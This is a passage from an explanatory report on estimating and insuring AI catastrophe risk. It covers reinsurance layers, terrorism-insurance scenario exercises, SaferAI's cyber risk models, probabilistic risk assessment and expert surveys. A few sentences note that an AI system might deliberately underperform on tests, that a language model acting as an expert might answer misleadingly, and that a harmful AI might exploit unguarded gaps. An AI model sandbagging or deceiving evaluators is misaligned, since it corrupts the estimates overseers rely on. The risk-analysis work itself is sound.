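Nobody has shown anything similar for harm from AI. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of about 54,000 AI incidents, finds an approximate power law in the number of news reports per incident, but news reports measure attention, not damage. Data on severe harm are scarce even for self-driving vehicles. Of the incidents that *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* examined, 96 percent were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial", too few to estimate how quickly incidents become rarer as severity increases. The relationship between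 severity and frequency may also be changing, since Trout and colleagues find that incidents per use are falling while the largest losses appear to be growing.

Some AI catastrophes may be sudden jumps rather than larger versions of small failures. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models them as jumps that occur when an underlying quantity crosses a threshold. A system could then produce only minor faults until it reached the threshold, and even a model that fit those faults well would fail to predict the jump. The argument is mathematical and does not show that real AI systems behave this way.

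A single law most plausibly describes both small and large failures when they spread through a shared supplier, because the same kind of fault in an AI model could stop one clinic or every hospital that uses it. An analyst would still have to show that the tail exponent stays the same from one period to the next, as it did for nuclear accidents. The analyst could estimate the upper limit from a list of the hospitals that depend on the model. Like plate movement, the list is evidence that does not rely on past disasters. For an AI-assisted biological attack, an analyst could not get the exponent or the limit from a record of thousands of frauds.

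## How insurers and reinsurers price losses no one has yet claimed for

Insurers regularly sell cover against losses that nobody has yet suffered, and they have to set a price even when they are unsure how often those losses will occur. They pass much of the largest risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. A property insurer in Florida might pay for ordinary storm damage itself and buy reinsurance for part of the cost of a severe hurricane. If the reinsurer also covers earthquakes in Japan and floods in Britain, a single disaster is less likely to bankrupt it.

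An underwriter decides which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, working from either past claims or exposure. To price from claims, the underwriter averages what earlier years cost and adjusts for inflation and growth. To price from exposure, the underwriter starts with the property or activity covered today and estimates how often losses of each size will occur, usually with data from a much wider group.

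### A layer of cover that has never paid out

Reinsurers often sell cover in layers. Suppose an insurer covers 200 factories worth $50 million each, and a reinsurer agrees to pay the part of any fire loss above $10 million. In five years no fire has cost that much, so an estimate based only on the insurer's own claims would put the cost of the layer at zero.

Records from thousands of similar factories give a different answer. Each year, one factory in 100 has a fire. Of these fires, 95 percent cost $2 million, 4 percent cost $20 million and 1 percent destroy the factory. For 200 factories, this means:

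| Cost of the fire | Fires per year | Reinsurer pays per fire | Average yearly cost to the reinsurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1.90 | $0 | $0 |
| $20 million | 0.08 | $10 million | $0.8 million |
| $50 million | 0.02 | $40 million | $0.8 million |
| All fires | 2.00 | | $1.6 million |

A fire reaches the layer about once in ten years, so there is a 61 percent chance of no such fire in five years. A reinsurer that charged nothing for the layer because it had no past claims would lose $1.6 million a year on average. If the insurer took on another 100 factories, the expected annual loss would rise to $2.4 million at once, although the claims history would be the same.

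The premium has to be higher than the expected cost, because investors want a return for putting their money at risk. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use a formula of this kind to price cover for AI agents:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases

Here θ (theta) is a general margin and λ (lambda) is an extra charge for extreme losses. In the worst 5 percent of years, the factory reinsurer pays about $22 million on average. If θ is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, both chosen for illustration, the premium is about $3.0 million, nearly twice the expected loss.

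Exposure matters for AI agents because the same mistake can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. In a simulated set of customers, Xu and colleagues found that charging everyone the same price for the same product made low-exposure customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while customers in finance received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The factory reinsurer could use fire rates from thousands of other factories, but AI agents have no comparable claims history, so Xu and colleagues had to combine simulated customers with records of agents at work and assumptions about what each failure would cost.

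Cyber insurers also use sets of simulated events to partly make up for missing claims data. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes a model of self-spreading ransomware that attacks a common operating system. The Treasury ran it on a portfolio that imitated the policies of 61 insurers. Losses were zero at the 20-year and 50-year return periods, $3.3 billion at 100 years and $49.2 billion at 1,000 years. The expected annual loss was $239 million, yet an insurer could easily go 50 years without a claim. The precedent the Treasury cites, the 2017 WannaCry attack, cost insurers an estimated $60 million, less than 2 percent of the modelled 100-year loss. The larger figures therefore depend far more on the model than on claims.

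### Prescribed scenarios

Insurers can estimate what an event would cost without knowing how often it happens. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program has made them do so every year since 2017. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, quotes the instructions for an exercise set in Atlanta. In this scenario, a car bomb explodes at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, 19 September 2023, at the corner of Central Avenue SW and Upper Alabama Street. The bomb contains 15,000 curies of caesium-137 and 100 pounds of TNT, and a south-westerly wind of 5 to 10 miles an hour carries the caesium about 10 kilometres. These details let an insurer map the contaminated area and add up its policies there.

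The U.S. Treasury reported in 2024 that insurers put their combined loss at about $10.1 billion. More than half, $5.8 billion, would fall on captive insurers, which companies set up to insure their own risks. Captives would also receive $4.4 billion of the $4.5 billion in federal payments, because their deductibles are relatively small. No claims record could have shown how these losses and payments would be divided. The total is probably too low, because the Treasury did not ask small insurers and left out liability claims, which by one estimate made up 12 percent of losses from the 11 September 2001 attacks.

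The 2026 exercise is closer to an AI failure. In the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo jet over data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider across the United States. Each insurer must choose the provider whose failure would cost that insurer the most. A quarter of the service returns after 18 hours, another quarter after 36, another after 72 and the rest after 168, so the average outage lasts about three days.

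Insurers estimated the loss at about $14.6 billion. Cyber policies accounted for about $12.9 billion, roughly eight times the losses from property damage and injured workers. The exercise shows accumulation, the build-up of losses from one event across many policies. An insurer with customers in every state may still find that most of them depend on the same cloud provider. The estimate depends on the Treasury's assumptions. Insurers had to accept its recovery times and assume that policy exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure would not apply, but they might dispute both in a real attack.

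Lloyd's of London is a market in which groups of investors called syndicates insure unusual and large risks. Its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* lists 11 events for which every syndicate must estimate its losses in 2026. They include two Atlantic windstorms in succession, a Japanese earthquake, a terrorist attack and a cyber event, but no separate AI failure. Lloyd's adds up the estimates to see whether the whole market could pay. Each syndicate must also describe two more events that could cause large losses and that the other scenarios miss. This gives people who know a particular business a reason to look for gaps in the central list.

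The US exercise covers more companies than the Lloyd's scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues report that 57 underwriting firms took part in the Lloyd's scenarios in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more insurers in the US exercise in 2017. They estimate that the US exercise costs $4 million to $7 million a year, although insurers pay for their own work. The Treasury estimates that the 2026 form takes an insurer about 90 hours to complete.

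More participants make the estimated loss more reliable, but they don't show how often an attack would happen. The expected insured loss from the Atlanta attack would be $101 million a year if it occurred once in 100 years, but $1 million a year if it occurred once in 10,000 years.

### When nobody knows the frequency

After the attacks of September 2001, most insurers stopped covering terrorism. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, they judged the possible losses unacceptably high for the premiums they charged. Many insurers that still offered cover raised their prices sharply, according to a committee report from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). This disrupted new construction and made cover harder to find for employers with many workers in one place, in cities such as New York and San Francisco.

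An insurer's mildest response to uncertainty is to charge more. If the factory reinsurer could not tell whether large fires came once in ten years or three times as often, the expected cost could be anywhere between $1.6 million and $4.8 million. A cautious underwriter would base the premium on a figure near the top of that range, so the premium would reflect the underwriter's uncertainty as well as the risk.

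Insurers can also limit what they pay for each event or exclude some events altogether. They have good reason to do so when one failure could strike all their customers. Suppose an insurer covers many hospitals that use the same AI model. In an ordinary year, claims average $10,000 per hospital. With a probability q of 1 percent a year, the model fails everywhere and the average claim is $1 million. Xu and colleagues give the variance of the average claim as the number of customers grows:

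variance → q(1 − q) × (average claim in a shared failure − average claim in an ordinary year)²

The standard deviation, the square root of this, is about $98,500 per hospital, or about five times the expected claim of $19,900. It stays the same whether the insurer has 1,000 hospitals or 100,000, because selling more policies doesn't reduce the uncertainty from a shared accident as it does for separate ones.

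Regulators require insurers to hold capital against bad years. The European Union's Solvency II rules set the amount so that an insurer should survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer facing the three storms in the earlier table would meet this standard with $200 million of capital, but the $5 billion storm would still bankrupt it.

Pools spread losses too large for one company. For accidents at American nuclear power plants, a group of insurers provides $500 million of liability cover per site. If damage to the public exceeds that, the operators of all 94 reactors contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues mention a modelled attack on nuclear plants that would cost more than $240 billion. Not all of that would be liability, but the industry-wide pool would still be far too small.

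Governments can take on part of what remains. If the whole industry's losses from terrorism are large enough, the U.S. Treasury pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above 20 percent of its eligible premiums from the year before. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $500 million, for a total of $300 million. After an attack as costly as the Atlanta one, the Treasury would recover 140 percent of what it paid through surcharges on all commercial policyholders. The programme is capped at $100 billion, whereas one modelling firm's estimates for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks run up to $625 billion.

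With this support, insurers returned to the market. They earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, not counting captive insurers, although the Treasury says there have been too few terrorism losses for insurers to base prices on past claims, as they usually do.

Most of these responses protect the insurer without reducing the underlying risk. An exclusion does not make an attack less likely, and a backstop moves the bill to other policyholders or taxpayers. Cover can increase the risk if it makes the customer less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways insurers have countered this problem, such as auditing customers, funding safety research and refusing cover to those who ignore safety standards. It also reports critics' evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win business and settled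 for superficial compliance checks.

Xu and colleagues tested the difference between pricing a risk and preventing it. Using 1,000 records of AI agents working on software, they simulated a rule that sent an action to human review or a restricted test environment whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. The average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases fell by 72 percent. A more accurate premium alone would have changed who paid for the damage without reducing it. The loss figures were estimates rather than actual insurance claims, so the study is stronger evidence that prevention reduces losses than that it reduces them by exactly 72 percent.

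### The market for AI cover

Insurers already carry a lot of AI risk without having priced it. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues describe this "silent coverage" in cyber, professional and general liability policies that do not mention AI. If an AI agent gives a client bad advice, for example, the insurer may have to pay under the firm's ordinary professional policy. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest that some underwriters are too confident.

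Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to their policies. The exclusions clarify the insurer's position but leave customers without cover. They might reduce harm indirectly if companies respond by using AI more cautiously. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors, though the survey does not show that a lack of insurance was the reason.

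Some policies explicitly cover AI, but Trout and colleagues call them early and inconsistent. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports that existing products will probably absorb a few large AI losses first. Trout and colleagues think explicit cover worth billions of dollars per company is possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data, standards and catastrophe models. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this market's growth. The paper also advises insurers to exclude losses they cannot yet insure, including those from the failure of an AI model's supplier. Three suppliers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so this exclusion would remove cover for one of the most plausible sources of a very large loss.

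Insurers disagree about whether to start small and wait for claims. In Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers risk 'silent AI' without exposure visibility* (2026), Raphael Troitzsch of the Boston Consulting Group recommends that insurers start by covering specific risks with fixed limits, then widen the cover as data accumulates. Trout and colleagues argue that claims data will be out of date by the time there is enough of it to use. They say the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that pace it would grow 512-fold in three years, and claims from the first year would involve a very different technology.

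Troitzsch's approach suits frequent, limited losses such as mistaken refunds, where even one year's claims are informative and a mispriced policy does little damage. It does not work for a failure that hits every customer of one supplier, because insurers would learn almost nothing about it from several years of small claims. Trout and colleagues propose using test results in place of the missing claims data. Tests are available before any loss, but underwriters would still have to work out how to convert a score into dollars.

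Insurers lack capacity as well as data. Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Powering AI Create Unprecedented Risk Accumulation Challenges for Insurers* reports that a single data centre project can cost $20 billion before anyone installs the equipment. Financing terms require cover for the full replacement value, and the industry can supply only a fraction of that at competitive rates, even though insurers understand buildings well. For cyber losses, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that private reinsurers cannot overcome the market's structural limits and called for a separate federal reinsurance programme.

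Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up, say, $100 million and receive interest. If a specified disaster occurs, the insurer keeps the money; otherwise, the investors get it back. Trout and colleagues list such bonds among possible ways to pay for the largest AI losses, along with government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers it would cover. The losses they have in mind would come from AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems.

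A bond also gives a rough market estimate of a disaster's probability. If investors would lose everything in the disaster, and they demand 5 percent a year above the safe interest rate, they probably think its chance is below 5 percent a year, since part of the 5 percent is a reward for taking the risk. But investors need some basis for this estimate, and Carpenter and colleagues expect that bond markets, like insurers, would need data that is very hard to obtain for AI.

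### Can insurance prices rank AI risks?

A regulator could rank AI risks by what insurers charge to cover them, instead of relying on incident counts or speculation. This is attractive because underwriters lose money when they are wrong, they revise their prices regularly, and every price is in the same unit.

The difficulty is that a premium reflects what the insurer may have to pay, which can be far less than the harm. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little reason to insure against larger claims. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose an AI developer could pay at most $50 billion and bought full cover up to that amount for two hypothetical disasters:

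| Disaster | Frequency | Total harm | Expected harm per year | Premium before loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional power failure | Once in 100 years | $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Engineered pandemic | Once in 1,000 years | $5 trillion | $5 billion | $50 million |

The pandemic's expected harm is ten times as large, but it costs a tenth as much to insure. A policy limit of $1 billion would lower the premiums to $1 million for the pandemic and $10 million for the other risk, so the risk with more expected harm would still cost less to insure.

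A higher limit would help only up to the amount someone could pay. Losses of $5 trillion would exceed the capital of any insurer, and after a disaster that killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim. The damage can also far exceed the claims. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did after the September 2001 attacks.

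Uncertainty also raises prices, so a poorly understood risk can look worse than a well-understood one with the same expected loss. Government support lowers them, and the Treasury says workers' compensation premiums would probably be higher without the terrorism programme. Neither silent coverage nor an excluded risk has a separate price. If a regulator treated a missing price as zero, the pandemic would fall to the bottom of the list, as it does in a count of incidents. Harms for which victims rarely sue, such as unfair loan refusals, would also rank too low.

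Prices are more useful for comparing similar products under the same policy terms. If several insurers charged a hospital five times as much to insure an AI system that changes prescriptions as to insure one that drafts letters, a regulator would have good reason to inspect the prescription system sooner.

To obtain prices for larger risks, Trout proposes that governments require the main AI developers to buy cover for catastrophes that policies usually exclude, ideally from a mutual that specialises in them. Developers could not meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Each member of the mutual would have a reason to watch the others, because a disaster at one would cost them all. Premiums would still reflect losses only up to the policy limit, but a regulator could use the estimates behind them, such as who depends on each model and what its failure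 would cost, to count the harm above the limit as well.

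## Building a loss estimate for an AI event without precedent

Analysts can estimate the frequency of an unprecedented catastrophe by breaking it into steps, because some of those steps may happen every week. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this for reactor accidents in 1975, in what Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of the method.

### From a scenario to a yearly rate

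The analyst chooses a scenario, breaks it into steps, finds data for the steps that have any, asks experts about the rest, simulates the chain and reports a range. Suppose criminals sabotage an AI model that thousands of hospitals use. They have to get into the supplier's network, alter the model without anyone noticing, and get the altered version to the hospitals before the supplier withdraws it. The analyst can multiply the probabilities of these steps only if each step is necessary for the disaster and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

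| Input | Estimate | Possible basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 a year | Records of attacks on software suppliers |
| Criminals get into the network | 0.2 | The same records |
| They alter the model unnoticed | 0.1 | Tests by security staff on a copy of the model |
| The altered model reaches hospitals | 0.05 | Expert judgement |

These hypothetical figures give

5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 events a year

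or one event in 200 years. If each would cost $10 billion, the expected annual loss is $50 million.

The three probabilities are uncertain. Suppose the true value of each has a 90 percent chance of lying between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each probability, multiplies them together and then by the five attempts, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible rates.

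The average of that spread is higher than 0.005. If the true rate is three times the estimate, it is 0.010 higher, but if it is a third of the estimate, it is only 0.003 lower. How much higher the average is depends on the shape of the distribution. Assume that each probability is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then σ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668, and

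mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

If the three errors are independent, their variances add up to 3 × 0.668² = 1.34, and the mean is e^0.67 times the median, or about twice as large. If the errors are perfectly correlated, their standard deviations add up to 2.00, and the mean is about seven times the median.

| | Independent errors | Errors that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Median rate per year | 0.005 | 0.005 |
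| Mean rate per year | 0.0098 | 0.037 |
| 90% range | 0.0007 to 0.034 | 0.0002 to 0.14 |
| Expected annual loss | $98 million | $372 million |

Errors with a common cause are correlated. For example, an analyst who underestimates what criminals can do with AI will probably set all three probabilities too low.

The $372 million figure depends heavily on the lognormal assumption. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the highest 5 percent of draws, which lie above the 90 percent range. A lognormal distribution can also produce impossible probabilities above 1, and capping them at 1 reduces the mean from 7.4 to 6.6 times the median. An analyst should therefore report the range and the assumptions about errors next to any average.

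### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, has applied this procedure to cybercrime. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use it to build nine models. Each model multiplies four factors:

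expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI could raise all four factors. If it raised each by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as large, although no single change would look alarming.

The team described each attack by its attacker, target and method, which gave 560 possible combinations. It kept nine that were realistic and likely to become easier with AI, most of which had been common in the past. These range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

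For each scenario, the team first estimated a baseline, the loss if attackers got no significant help from AI. Most of the data came from the previous two or three years, before attackers used AI widely. These data are patchy because many attacks go unreported. One specialist reviewed each baseline.

The team then connected an AI system's abilities to the four factors, using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI system could do and estimated how likely attackers with that system would be to succeed at a given step. With these estimates, the team can convert a benchmark score into an estimated loss, even for scores that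 no system has reached yet.

A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram of events in which arrows show what each event depends on. When attackers need to complete every step, the network multiplies the probabilities. When either of two independent routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one succeeds, as seismologists do for several faults. If the criminals in the hospital example had a second way into the network, with a 0.1 chance of success, their chance of getting in would rise from 0.2 to 0.28, and the yearly rate would rise from 0.005 to 0.007.

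In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was for fraudulent emails from amateurs. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could do every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios, so the number of attempts could keep growing if a defence only made attacks harder to complete.

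Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine specialists took part, and each had to provide about 50 estimates for the model. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts. In the scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The humans predicted a much larger increase in total loss, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated estimates may be systematically too low.

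The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are not reassuring. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the hospital example, ignoring the uncertainty altogether would cut the mean rate from 0.0098 to 0.005, although the risk would be no smaller.

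Other simplifications push the estimates in different directions. The models assume that attackers bypass all of an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not respond, which inflates the estimated losses. They also tend to understate rare, enormous losses, because experts gave ranges for the average damage but not for how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the models more useful for comparisons. A regulator using the models now would have to enter current benchmark scores, and a benchmark cannot measure further progress once AI systems can do every task in it.

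### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

SaferAI's method starts from a chosen set of scenarios, whereas Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues start from the AI system, adapting the probabilistic risk assessment that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Engineers traditionally draw fault trees and event trees for these assessments. A fault tree begins with an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree begins with one failure and follows what could happen next. Engineers who use either diagram assume that they can list most of the possible failures in advance.

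Because no such list exists, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors examine the system under four headings, which Jackson and colleagues describe as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the actions its setting allows, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors consider how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. For example, a medical system could help a poisoner by giving accurate advice, or harm a patient by misleading a doctor. The assessors then trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible.

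Murray and colleagues report the formula that the framework suggests for the likelihood of a scenario:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

This chain has only three links, so experts estimate fewer numbers, but each number covers more and is harder to check against data.

Assessors place the likelihood in a broad band and combine it with one of several severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to place the risk on a ten-level scale. Suppose one band ran from 0.001 to 0.01 events a year and the next from 0.01 to 0.1. The hospital example's median of 0.005 and its mean of 0.0098 with independent errors would both fall in the lower band. The mean of 0.037, for errors that move together, would fall in the higher one. Bands therefore show only large disagreements. They are less helpful to a funder choosing between two risks in the same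 band, since one could be almost ten times as likely as the other.

The framework should miss fewer scenarios than a hand-picked list, but it takes more work. Murray and colleagues think choosing among the resulting scenarios could be overwhelming.

Regulators may only need to know whether a risk exceeds a legal threshold. California requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Jackson and colleagues describe a Bayesian network, which some of them developed, that estimates the chance of crossing such a threshold and includes both attacks and defences. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so they struggle to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. They also need many estimates. If an event has ten direct causes, each either present or absent, experts may have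 to supply 1,024 probabilities for that event alone.

### Dark speculation

All of these methods depend on someone thinking of the danger. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose an institution that would keep looking for new dangers. They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Writers would describe a new catastrophe in detail, which moves it from unimagined to imagined, and underwriters would estimate its frequency and cost. The institution would add their estimate to those for observed events, publish the total and commission another scenario. The US terrorism exercise already works partly like this, but it does not ask insurers for a frequency.

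Carpenter and colleagues want the writers to be independent of the underwriters. A gripping story may still be unlikely, and underwriters who didn't write it can more easily give it a frequency close to zero. The most useful stories also include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster, so defenders know where to act.

The paper compares this process with an analyst who relies on observed events and notices each imagined risk only with probability π. If the underwriters estimate that a risk has a yearly frequency λ and an average cost ξ, the analyst's estimate falls short of theirs by an average of

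(1 − π) × λ × ξ

In the hospital example, λξ is $50 million a year. An analyst with a 20 percent chance of noticing the risk would include $10 million on average, a shortfall of $40 million.

Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall "bias", but they measure it against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. Suppose the true expected loss were only $5 million a year. The analyst's $10 million would be closer to the truth than the underwriters' $50 million, but the formula would still give a shortfall of $40 million. They exclude this possibility by assuming that the analyst cannot estimate imagined risks better than the process can. They also assume that the underwriters' errors about costs average out to zero. Without these assumptions, the model supports only the weaker conclusion that an analyst who leaves out a possible loss underestimates it.

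Two more of the model's results depend on its assumptions. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, because the model assumes that ordinary analysts gradually get better at noticing new risks. More detailed stories make the underwriters' estimates less scattered but do not change their average, because the model assumes that detail reduces random error.

In the model, people can also overreact. If underwriters are as frightened as the writers, one inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful technology, a mistake that an analyst who never heard the story would avoid. Carpenter and colleagues show that independent underwriters can prevent this mistake, but only if they become sceptical enough as the stories become more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to test whether real underwriters would do so is to try the process.

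The basic model treats catastrophes as independent events, although one new hacking technique could lead to a series of attacks. Publishing every scenario might also backfire. Criminals could learn from the scenarios, and an AI system with harmful goals might choose actions nobody had thought to guard against. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make them harder for outsiders to check.

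### Where the estimates go wrong

A Bayesian network can include a "leak", a small probability that the disaster happens by a route nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the hospital example, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success by the listed route, so a leak of another 1 in 1,000 would double the estimate. Leaving scenarios out of a total also makes it too low. At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised, participants warned that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds.

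A lower bound can still justify spending. If sabotage of the hospital model costs at least $50 million a year on average, a $5 million defence that halves the risk is worth buying, whatever other losses the analyst has missed. But a lower bound cannot show that a system is safe enough to release.

Double counting can make an estimate too low or too high. Suppose security software stops half of all attacks, and the analyst allows for it when estimating both the chance that an attacker gets into the network and the chance that they alter the model. The final estimate will be half what it should be. Murray and colleagues avoid this by leaving out a step, or setting its probability to 100 percent, when other steps already reflect its difficulty.

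Adding the losses from overlapping scenarios overstates the total. One of the nine cyber models covers criminals who sell stolen passwords, and it includes the cost of ransomware attacks by the buyers. If a separate ransomware model also included those attacks, adding the two would count the damage twice.

Ignoring dependence between steps can cause much larger errors. Suppose an attack has three steps and 10 percent of attackers succeed at each. One attacker in 1,000 completes all three if the steps are independent, but one in ten does if the same skilled attackers succeed every time. For the SaferAI models, experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, which deals with part of this problem. The simulation also draws all its values from one expert at a time, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together. But the models do not link the number of attackers to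 their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

Modelling every such link soon becomes impractical. Jackson and colleagues note that five inputs have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten inputs have 45. The most serious common cause may be a faulty test of the AI system. If the testers did not try hard enough, or the system deliberately performed badly, every estimate based on the test score would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other input if they included it.

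Breaking a scenario into more steps gives experts narrower questions, but it also adds guesses. Experts may imagine different attacks when they answer, so their combined estimates describe no attack that could happen. Many of the workshop's participants doubted that the available data justified more complicated models, which can give a false sense of accuracy. Better data on one step may help less than expected. In the hospital example with independent errors, the final rate could be wrong by a factor of 6.7 in either direction, and learning one of the three probabilities exactly would reduce that factor only to 4.7.

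Nobody can check the final figure by waiting, because a decade without the hospital disaster would be likely even if its true rate were ten times the estimate.

Analysts can test parts of a model instead. Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention, but it doesn't suggest that the other nine were correct. Checking a prediction against what happens would be a stronger test. One SaferAI model implies that ransomware groups will make many more attempts once AI can do every BountyBench task, and security firms should be able to see an increase of that size. But criminal methods change at the same time as AI, so it would be hard to show that AI caused the increase.

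### What the workshop left open

The workshop brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Jackson and colleagues published its findings in 2026. Their team includes people who developed SaferAI's models and the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, so they know the problems first-hand but also have a stake in the field's success.

A consensus was emerging that the field needs several models rather than one. Two models might put the expected loss from hospital sabotage at $50 million and $500 million a year, yet both predict that checking updates before release would prevent more damage than tighter network security. A regulator could act on that shared result without knowing which total was right. The result would be weaker evidence if both models relied on the same experts or benchmarks. There is no settled way to combine models that disagree.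 Weather forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well, but models of AI catastrophes have no such track record.

The models are also hard to keep current. Most describe one attack against fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders adapt within days. Participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but generally thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, should prompt a revision. The baseline will also become harder to estimate because, as criminals come to use AI routinely, fewer records will show what they could do without it.

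Participants disagreed about using language models as experts. Human specialists who understand both AI and a field such as biology are scarce, and a SaferAI risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work. Language models are much cheaper, but they would be judging the danger from systems like themselves. A system that recognised the purpose of the questions might give misleading answers. Jackson and colleagues recommend further testing and human oversight.

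The methods are least developed for some of the most severe risks. Cybersecurity modellers can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to divide an attack into standard steps. Nothing equivalent exists for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation or loss of control over AI systems. Loss of control also has no historical cases and no meaningful baseline without AI.

It is also unclear who should do this work. Some participants wanted developers to produce the first risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models. They also wanted no organisation to both advise and audit the same developer. Evaluators need details that could help an attacker, so participants favoured publishing general findings and giving the full scenarios only to trusted bodies. A developer that reveals a danger before it has a remedy may face lawsuits, so without legal protection it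 has a strong reason to keep the scenario secret.

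## How far to trust expert probabilities of AI catastrophe

When neither records nor tests provide a probability, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. In scenario models, they use it to estimate single steps of an attack. MIT's survey of 272 experts used it for whole categories of risk. For 18 of 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 percent or more.

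### The Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was in the next five years. The experts did this for "business as usual", with no new safeguards against AI risks, and again for a scenario in which companies and governments take "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

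These are the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
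| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

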